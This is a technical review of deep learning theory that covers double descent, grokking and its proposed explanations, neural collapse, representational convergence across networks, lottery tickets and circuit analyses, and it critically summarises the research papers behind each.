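Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, kept the wrong labels the same in every network. Their theory starts from the fact that a model's cross-entropy loss is also the average length of the code needed to record the labels with its help. A model that has to learn the right probabilities from examples needs a longer code than one that already knows them. They prove an upper bound on this extra length, made up of four terms:

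- the effect of a true distribution that the network cannot represent exactly
- the unavoidable cost, in the worst case, of not knowing the right weights in advance, which never falls as the model class grows
- the cost of starting from an imperfect prior over the weights
- the cost of using one best-fitting network instead of averaging over all plausible ones

Cheng and Spiegel attribute much of the peak to the last term. To test this, they trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD and compared them with averaged predictions from a noisy version of SGD designed to sample plausible weights. With 20% of labels randomized, the loss of the single networks peaked near the threshold, while the loss of the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

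They then randomized every label, which makes the first term zero because a network can represent equal probabilities exactly. The best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. At one width near the threshold, single networks had a mean loss of 8.659, whereas the averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303. The single networks were extremely confident about random labels, and their mean loss was as high as if they had given every correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800.

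However, a network that had learned nothing and always gave equal probabilities would also score 2.303. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effects of the prior and the added noise, which may have kept the sampled networks from fitting the labels. Averaging ordinary SGD networks is a fairer test. When 20% of the labels were random, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak in classification error. When all the labels were random, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in the loss but didn't remove it. Averaging therefore helps, but it may not explain the whole difference. As Cheng and Spiegel acknowledge, they did not measure the terms of the bound directly, and the bound may be loose.

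In linear regression, if the true weights are drawn from a bell curve with the right width, averaging over all weight settings in proportion to their plausibility gives exactly the same fit as regularizing with the penalty λ = d · v/s.

### Language models

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call double descent an edge case, partly because it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. They suggest that regularization and early stopping may explain its absence.

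The amount of text is probably a simpler explanation. If each token carries about 2 nats (2.9 bits) of surprisal, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize roughly 10 billion tokens at the capacity Morris and colleagues measured. The 8-billion-parameter model they mention had about 1,500 times as much training text, and language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. It is therefore far below the interpolation threshold, and in that regime larger models should do better.

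Language models can get near the threshold when they train repeatedly on a small amount of text. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) compares ordinary next-token models under this kind of training with discrete diffusion models, which learn to repair corrupted passages. The diffusion models stayed below the threshold over a wider range of sizes. By the calculation above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for many passes on about 10 billion tokens would be close to the peak. In Nakkiran and colleagues' translation experiments, which used at most 200,000 sentences, stopping training at the lowest test loss was enough to avoid the peak.

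## Grokking

Some networks fit their training data perfectly but do badly on new data for thousands more steps, then become almost perfectly accurate on new data too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this delayed generalization its name. It resembles the second descent of test error during long training, but the change can be much larger, from chance to near-perfect accuracy.

### The original experiment

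Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. In this operation, a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, after discarding multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations they appeared in.

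The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 equations and fitted them in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000, after about 110,000 passes through the training data. The test loss climbed for most of the first 100,000 steps before it fell again.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, combining permutations of five objects, the training set had to include roughly a quarter of the table for the network to generalize. Near that point, removing 1% of the table from the training set raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table would make the median time five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. Grokking therefore appears near the smallest dataset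 from which the network can generalize in the time available. Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others.

### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network had learned by the end of such a run. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

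Addition modulo 113 is like moving around a clock with 113 hours. The network converts each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then adds the two angles using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of

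cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

which is 1 when c is correct.

For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. With k = 14, the angle for 70 is 242.1° (after removing full turns), with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The angle for 60 is 156.1°, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum. These correspond to an angle of 38.2°, which is also the angle for 17.

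One frequency is not enough. At k = 14, eight hours on the clock correspond to 112/113 of a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores almost as well as 17. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies:

| k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total, if all count equally | 5 | 1.395 |

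The evidence for this circuit is unusually strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the actual scores with that sum lowered the test loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Progress before the jump

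Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism is forming. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies the circuit uses, and measures how well the circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is computed with those five removed, and measures how well the network performs without the circuit. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped.

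They divided training into three phases:

1. Memorization: the network fits the training pairs without a general method.
2. Circuit formation: the circuit grows gradually, while test accuracy is still low.
3. Cleanup: weight decay removes the memorizing components.

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the network has already learned the general method. Until then, the memorizing components were presumably interfering with its answers to new pairs. As with induction heads, performance improves suddenly after the underlying mechanism has developed gradually.

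*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at step 5,000 would therefore not know which five frequencies to look for, or whether the network would grok at all.

### Three explanations of the delay

Varma and colleagues (2023) explain grokking as a competition between two circuits. The network quickly forms a memorizing circuit. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly, but it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it.

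On this account, memorizing requires more squared weight with each extra example, while a general rule requires about the same amount for any number. Suppose memorizing adds one unit of squared weight for every ten examples, and the general circuit needs 200 units. The general circuit then needs less than memorizing above 2,000 examples and more below. If a network has grokked and training continues on only 1,000 of its examples, it should go back to memorizing and stop generalizing. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Near the critical size, where the two solutions need equal squared weight, they expected test accuracy to rise late and only to a moderate level, which they call semi-grokking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their experiments confirmed both predictions. This is better evidence than a fit to existing curves, because nobody had reported either effect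 before.

*Omnigrok* (2022) also attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Above a critical size, the training loss is low but the test loss is high, so a network that starts with large weights fits the data quickly, and its weights then shrink slowly towards a size at which it generalizes. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules too, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a somewhat non-standard set-up.

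Kumar and colleagues (2024) attribute grokking to a change from lazy training, in which the network fits the data with nearly fixed features, to rich training, in which it learns features that suit the task. On this account, a larger output scale should lengthen the delay because it keeps training lazy for longer. The delay should also depend on how well the initial features suit the task and on the amount of data. Grokking does not require weight decay.

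The third explanation, from Prieto and colleagues (2025), concerns why grokking sometimes doesn't happen. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by enlarging all its output scores. In 32-bit arithmetic with two possible answers, once the correct answer's score is about 17 higher than the other, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would raise the correct score then vanishes, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse. As Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) summarize in *To Grok Grokking*, Prieto and colleagues conclude that these rounding errors prevent grokking in networks without regularization. More precise arithmetic should therefore let such networks grok. This explanation can be combined with either of the others because it covers only what stops the slow progress and leaves open what that progress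 consists of.

### Grokking without weight decay

Cases without weight decay are a good test of these accounts. In the most famous example, a million-step run on division, Power and colleagues switched weight decay off to show how late generalization can begin. But Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization. The two results may not conflict. Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps, and the network of Power and colleagues had hardly begun to generalize by then either. Softmax collapse could also have stopped one network and not the other.

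Simpler models show what can take the place of weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. The useful feature always has the same sign as the label, but its values have a small size, ε. The model is

f = u · v · (useful feature) + w · (irrelevant features)

The weights w quickly exploit chance correlations between the irrelevant features and the training labels, so training accuracy soon becomes high. Meanwhile the useful feature's contribution, θ = εuv, grows slowly from a small starting value. Without weight decay, it follows approximately

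dθ/dt = 2εq · θ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the training labels' variance that the irrelevant features cannot fit. This is the same S-shaped growth as in the two-layer linear network. Making ε ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer.

Weight decay of strength λ lowers the final value of θ from 1 to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if that is negative. In one experiment, with 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, q is about 0.1 and ε is 0.01. A weight decay of 0.0001 leaves θ at 0.9, which is enough for 95% test accuracy. A weight decay of 0.001 reduces θ to zero, and the model never generalizes. So grokking doesn't require weight decay here, and too much prevents it.

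Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay in an even simpler case, a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent. The classifier learns a weight for each feature and a bias, which is a constant it adds to every prediction. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the gradient. If one class has many more of these than the other, they push the bias away from its best value of zero, and test accuracy can suffer. The weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bias slowly matters less. Once the bias has settled, halving its relative influence requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

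In this model, generalization improves as the weights get larger, whereas in *Omnigrok* it improves as they shrink, so grokking doesn't always require a shrinking norm. It doesn't always require a switch to rich training either, because the features of a linear classifier never change. In all these cases, a fast process fits the training data, and generalization depends on a slower process that differs from case to case. For modular addition with weight decay, circuit efficiency is still the best supported explanation because it correctly predicted new effects. It might also apply in a weaker form without weight decay. Gradient descent gradually turns the linear classifier's weights towards the direction that separates the classes most widely for a given norm, and something similar could favour efficient circuits in a transformer.

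### Formulas for the delay

Xu and colleagues prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples and starts from random values. In the simplest case, the target is always zero. In directions covered by the training data, gradient descent quickly removes the random starting weights. In all other directions the data provide no gradient, so only weight decay shrinks the weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength.

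With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 1 in the covered directions, training error falls by a factor of 100 in about 22 steps. With λ = 0.001, the error from the other directions takes about 23,000 steps to fall by the same factor. Halving λ doubles this time. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for any target that the model can represent. Given enough examples and features, a small enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long. In their experiments, two-layer neural networks responded to the settings in qualitatively the same way. In the linear model, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the random starting weights, whereas the network in modular addition builds a circuit during much of its delay.

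Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for transformers:

delay ∝ (1/γ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

The two norms are the sizes of the weights at memorization and after grokking. The rate γ at which weight decay shrinks the weights is ηλ for SGD and somewhat higher for AdamW. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a third task, sparse parity, the delay varied with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92) as the law predicts, and it correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio (r = 0.91). When a run reached memorization, a procedure based on the law could predict the remaining delay with an average error of 34.6%.

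The formula carries over poorly to other experiments. Truong and colleagues measured norm ratios of 7.5 to 28.5, and a γ of 0.00141 when ηλ was 0.001. If the law's unspecified constant factor is 1, these values give delays of about 1,400 to 2,400 steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used the same ηλ for transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, and the delay averaged 50,800 steps. The constant would have to be more than twenty times larger to fit this result, even though the experiments are similar, so the law is of little use for predicting delays. The likely cause is the amount of data, which enters the formula only through the norms. A fivefold longer delay would require raising the norm ratio to its fifth power, for example from 10 to 100,000.

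Truong and colleagues also prove that under regularized training, generalization can be delayed only if the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one. The proof treats the network as approximately linear near the memorizing solution, and their sufficient condition for this approximation is met only at widths far above the 128 they used. The theorem also doesn't cover training without weight decay, where grokking can still occur.

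### How reproducible grokking is

A single run is a poor guide to whether or when a network will grok. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network with five random seeds. Four of them grokked, with delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within 400,000 steps. Comparisons between architectures also depended on the settings. Networks with the GELU activation function never grokked with one combination of learning rate, weight decay and width, but all five did with another, over four times as fast on average as networks with ReLU. Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking occurs only when weight decay is within a narrow range.

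In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) wrote down predictions and pass criteria before testing them in transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. The tasks were tables with about 100 entries. A medium weight decay was expected to work best, but this pattern failed to appear even in the smallest model. At every model size, all 12 runs grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, and all 12 did at 0.3. At 0.01, 10 of 12 runs grokked in the smallest model and 1 of 12 in the largest. Too little weight decay may only delay grokking past the time limit.

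A second prediction, which set a limit on accuracy, also held. If a training set leaves out every sum with a particular first number, no network can learn what that number's symbol means, and Ootani could calculate the best accuracy any method could reach on the missing entries. None of 144 runs significantly exceeded this limit. Ootani also cites earlier experiments in which changing only the floating-point environment, for example by using a different processor, reversed the outcome for 16–19% of seeds but left the overall success rate about the same.

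### The model size at which grokking begins

A network that generalizes before it can memorize shows no delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* therefore predicts that grokking should begin at the model size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. For each size, it measures how long a small transformer takes to generalize on modular division and how long it takes to memorize random labels with the same information content.

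The two times follow fitted laws:

T_gen = A · p^(−0.452) / P^1.11 and T_mem = 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

where p is the modulus, P the number of parameters, A about 8 × 10^8, and f the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. For p = 113, the training labels contain about 43,000 bits, which a model with 55,000 parameters could just store. The two times become equal, at roughly 100 epochs, only at about 240,000 parameters. Models between these sizes could memorize the data but should learn the rule first. Small models did in fact generalize without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorize.

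Across ten values of p, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the predictions were consistently too high, and grokking typically began at a size 32% below the predicted one. One reason may be that networks fit true labels somewhat faster than random ones, so real memorization finishes earlier than T_mem. The test is also only partly independent, because T_gen comes from the same kind of run that shows whether there is a delay, and only the memorization time is measured separately.

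The laws also predict that above p ≈ 168 the dataset is so large that no model size will grok with every seed. The paper found five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. All five fall within the threshold's 95% interval of 149 to 193. Predicting results for a new task or new training settings requires recalibrating the laws, and the tests with different depths and initial weights were inconclusive. In the fitted law, larger models generalize in fewer epochs, but on Ootani's easiest task the median time to grok rose from 700 epochs in the smallest model to 2,300 in the largest. Ootani's larger models were deeper as well as wider and used a fixed learning rate, which could explain the difference.

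### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models train on most of their text about once. They have no small training set to fit perfectly and no matching test set, so researchers who look for grokking in pretraining have to redefine it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge. They then matched groups of training passages with groups of similar benchmark questions. Benchmark accuracy rose after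 the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. Different groups went through this process at different times, so Li and colleagues call it local grokking.

Meanwhile the model's routing kept changing. Different passages came to use more similar sequences of experts, and each passage's path became more consistent from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found that both similarity and consistency correlated strongly with benchmark scores. Developers could find these measures useful because they require no fine-tuning or test questions.

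The word "memorized" is doubtful here because a low loss on unseen text is already generalization, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has seen it. The grouping also partly determines the shape of the curves. Each group contains the questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, which guarantees a sharp rise. The order of events is more informative, but the model may learn to answer benchmark questions later simply because that is harder than predicting the next token.

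Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining caused the gains, and that Li and colleagues had no validation set. They built a closer equivalent of a training and a test set from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase containing the grammatical difference and the context needed to judge it. A pair counts as exposed if that phrase occurs word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and recorded when accuracy on each group reached 80% (guessing gives 50%).

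For five kinds of grammatical rule, the model learned to judge the exposed pairs correctly before the unexposed ones. The lag was longer than in random splits of the same sizes, and most of the improvement in the model's predictions of unexposed phrases came during this lag. But Muckatira and colleagues had dropped a sixth rule because it showed no lag, so the five do not show how common the effect is. The random splits rule out chance and group size as explanations, but not other differences between the groups. For example, phrases that occur word for word in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns earlier. And because a phrase counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, the model may have judged some pairs correctly before it had seen their phrases.

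Neither study shows the same phenomenon as the modular arithmetic experiments. In those experiments, the network trains on the same examples thousands of times and fits them while still failing on others from the same table. Pretraining uses far too much text to memorize, so it should usually favour generalizing over memorizing. Both studies do show that an ability can keep improving after a related loss has levelled off, but this is consistent with the ordinary view that skills develop at different times.

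Grokking in the original sense could still occur where a language model sees a small set of examples many times, as in fine-tuning or in heavily duplicated parts of the training text. To test this, developers could take a small table whose entries follow a rule, repeat some of the entries throughout pretraining, and leave out the rest. This kind of grokking would have occurred if the model at first answered only the repeated entries correctly, and the omitted ones much later.

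## What separately trained networks have in common

Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, down to the five frequencies it uses. A network trained on the same addition table from another seed could use the same method with other frequencies, or a different method. Any claim about how "models" work may likewise not hold for other networks, because researchers usually analyze only a few. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that anyone who averages a result over random seeds is already treating the differences between seeds as noise. Whether that is reasonable depends on the level of detail at which the networks are compared.

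### Neural collapse

Some of the closest agreement between networks is in the last layer of image classifiers. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers h, its last-layer activations, and gives each class c a score of w_c · h + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the training error had reached zero. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

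1. The activations for all training images in a class move towards their average, the class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all classes, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The weights w_c line up with the class means.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to h.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two is 120°. The general formula follows from the equal lengths and angles. If every class has the same number of images, the centred means add up to zero. With C classes and the lengths scaled to 1, the squared length of their sum is

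C + C(C − 1) · cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

This gives −1/2 for three classes, which is 120°, and about 96° for ten.

The nearest-mean rule also follows. The squared distance from h to a class mean m_c is ‖h‖² − 2h · m_c + ‖m_c‖². When all means have the same length, only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest h · m_c. That class also has the highest score once the weights line up with the means. Papyan and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier must have weights that line up with the means if the activations have collapsed and the means are evenly spread. A theory of training therefore needs to explain only the collapse and the even spread.

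These results come from datasets with equally many images per class, cross-entropy loss, weight decay and 300 or 350 epochs of training. In language-model pretraining, by contrast, some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can have several correct continuations, and the loss never gets close to zero. C equally spaced directions also need at least C − 1 dimensions, so a model of width 1,024 cannot hold one for each of 50,000 tokens.

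Papyan and colleagues suggest that collapse improves generalization. After the training error had fallen nearly to zero, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and one ImageNet network lost 2.7. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding but reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not show the same collapse on test images. A network that memorized random labels could also have this geometry on its training set. The angles depend only on the number of classes, so we can't use them to tell whether two networks use the same features to recognize a frog.

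### Comparing representations

To compare how two networks represent individual images, researchers give both networks the same images and compare which ones each network represents as similar to one another. They cannot simply match neurons by position, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, and the two networks may have different widths.

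Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the full tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares only the closest ones:

score = average over inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) is the equivalent set for network B. If k is 10 and the networks share two neighbours per input on average, the score is 0.2. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Model stitching is a more practical test, in which a trained linear layer connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible.

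Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented data more similarly to one another than weaker models did. The researchers then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the images the vision models represented as similar.

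Their theoretical argument starts from an idealized world in which pictures and words are both complete records of the same events. Some training methods make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance. If snow and skis occur together four times as often as chance would give, this is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the network learns from photographs or from text. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved the agreement.

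The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is well above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### How the measure affects the result

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Under global measures, chance similarity increases with network width, roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models produce 144 scores to choose from, while two 48-layer models produce 2,304.

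To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that images no longer matched their captions, and recomputed the highest score many times. They used the level that shuffled pairs exceed only 5% of the time, τ, as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

Calibration with τ = 0.4 reduces a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that only local neighbourhoods converge, although calibrated linear CKA was still positively correlated with ability.

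In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison changes both the scale and the kind of information used, because the global measures use distances or similarities while the local one uses only the identity of the neighbours. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two trees share. This overlap also generally grew with model capacity after calibration. When they also required the distances to match, the trend flattened for both measures. The tree measure is still partly local, though, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the tree.

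*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fit. This is stronger agreement than Gröger and colleagues found, because a rotation preserves all distances, but they compared the activations that inputs produce, not the directions that affect outputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity also depends on the data used for the comparison, and that there is still no consensus on what representations converge to.

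### Lottery tickets and connected solutions

Another approach is to compare the weights themselves. Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone, in no more steps. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the small network has drawn lucky starting weights. The experiment has five steps:

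1. Save the network's random starting weights.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, typically those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network.

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis strong, but the experiment finds the small network only after training the large one. Removing the weights in several rounds takes even more compute. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, getting down to 11% takes ten full training runs. The procedure is also very sensitive to hyperparameters, and attempts to find the tickets before training have had limited success. Even if they succeeded, it is unclear how much time current hardware would save by skipping scattered weights. Frankle himself has since said he doesn't think people should work on lottery tickets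 as a research area.

In a 2020 follow-up, Frankle and colleagues asked how early the outcome of training is settled. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random order of examples. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_A + α · θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

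Two trained networks are linearly connected if the error doesn't rise along the straight line between their weights. When two copies of a larger image network were trained on different random orders of the examples, they ended up linearly connected only if the network had trained for a while before it was copied. In these networks, resetting the weights to an early point in training, instead of the very start, also let lottery tickets (small subnetworks trained on their own) match the full network's accuracy. So the random order of examples affects which region a run ends in, but mainly early in training.

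Two networks can compute the same function even when there is a loss barrier between them. For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, trained to output 10 at x = 1, setting both weights to √10 or both to −√10 gives the same function. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero and the loss (ab − 10)²/2 is 50. Reordered neurons cause the same kind of barrier in larger networks. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that training runs with the same architecture but different starting weights often end in the same region of weight space once their neurons are matched. Raw weights are therefore a poor basis for comparing networks.

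### The same algorithm in different heads

Circuits describe what a network computes in more detail than similarity scores do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In one of their four tasks, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered and looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

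The same types of attention head appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, around the time the models learned the task. Later, some heads lost their function without any drop in performance, and different heads carried out the same overall algorithm. Larger models used more components to carry out this algorithm.

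The same type of attention head can play a different role in another model. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of names that have already appeared. These heads made the correct answer less likely in the model where other researchers first described this circuit, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong name.

This is good evidence that simple algorithms recur across model sizes, but weaker evidence that they recur across training runs. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, which may partly explain why the heads formed at similar times. The tasks were also easy enough for almost every model to reach the same final performance. Harder tasks with several possible strategies leave more room for differences.

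### Equal accuracy, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. They deliberately chose training strings that could all be classified correctly in two ways, either by checking that a string has as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking that its parentheses are properly nested. For example, "(())" passes both tests and "(()))" fails both. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind.

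The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested. Most models followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A small group judged these strings by their first symbol alone, although they couldn't have been relying on that rule for ordinary strings. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed.

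The attention patterns on ordinary strings helped to predict which rule a model would follow. Some heads distinguished the positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones, a sign of faulty nesting. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. However, when Li and colleagues removed these heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. The effect of removing a head was also only weakly correlated between ordinary and unfamiliar strings. An internal pattern can therefore predict a model's behaviour without causing it, and a causal test on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

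Pretrained networks can split in the same way. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained image model, to judge whether two shapes are the same. Five runs started from identical weights and differed only in how examples were grouped into batches. In the two settings that generalized best, most runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, while one or two did much worse on all three. Biderman and colleagues cite research linking such groups of runs to separate regions of the loss landscape. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

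### Features from sparse autoencoders

The tools researchers use to look inside a network can also introduce differences. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers inspect these directions, called features, and often give them labels such as "French text". Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can learn different features.

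Here the differences come from the autoencoder, so its list of features is not a complete inventory of what the model represents. One autoencoder might learn a single feature for dogs, while another might learn separate features for large and small dogs. A missing feature is especially hard to interpret, because an autoencoder trained with a different seed might have learned it. Researchers can train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur, but they still have to test whether the model uses them.

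### Which interpretations transfer

An interpretation of one network is most likely to transfer to another if it describes an algorithm and the types of components that carry it out, at least for simple tasks and models trained on similar data. It is unlikely to transfer if it depends on particular attention heads. Xu found that the heads involved in induction circuits can change even within one training run. Separately trained models agree to some extent on which inputs are similar, but not closely enough to show that two models will treat an unfamiliar input alike.

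Simon and colleagues count universal behaviour among the signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They want the theory to describe mainly coarse, aggregate statistics, so it can leave out details such as which attention head performs which function. But the rule a model applies to unfamiliar inputs is important, and it can vary with the random seed even when accuracy on familiar data stays the same.

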